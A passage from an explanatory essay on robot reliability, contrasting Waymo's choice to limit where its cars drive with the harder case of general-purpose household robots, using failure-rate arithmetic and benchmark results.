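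Waymo made the problem easier by choosing where its cars drive. Suppose 95% of trips are easy and fail once in 10,000, while the other 5% involve snow or unfamiliar roads and fail once in 100. The overall failure rate is

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006,

or about 6 in 10,000. By refusing the difficult 5%, the company cuts failures to 1 in 10,000 without improving the software at all. It can then expand as it gathers evidence from each new area.

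### From a city to a kitchen

Makers of other robots can copy this strategy by training a robot for one task in one building, much as a company might open a taxi service in one city. Training on 100 demonstrations helped a lot in RoboColosseum. Without it, robots succeeded less than a third of the time even on easy tasks. The trained robots are still far from working unsupervised. At 93.6% success, a robot that does 50 jobs a day would fail about three times a day, and someone would have to notice and fix each failure.

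A robot meant to do anything in any home lacks the main advantage of a restricted area, which is that its maker can exclude the difficult 5% in advance. In a home, the owner decides what to ask for and where to leave things. The robot would also need to recognise which requests to refuse, and the LIBERO policies that grasped at missing objects show that a robot may not notice when a task is impossible.

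Driving is also unusual among physical jobs. A car mostly has to avoid touching things, while a household robot has to handle them constantly, adjusting its grip and force for an egg or a saucepan. A car in trouble can often slow down and stop, but a robot that stops while carrying a full pot or helping somebody out of bed may cause an accident. Roads also have shared rules and decades of crash records, which give regulators a human standard to compare with. Nobody keeps similar records of how often people drop plates or leave the stove on, so even a developer with millions of hours of robot housework would find it hard to tell whether the robot was safer than a person.
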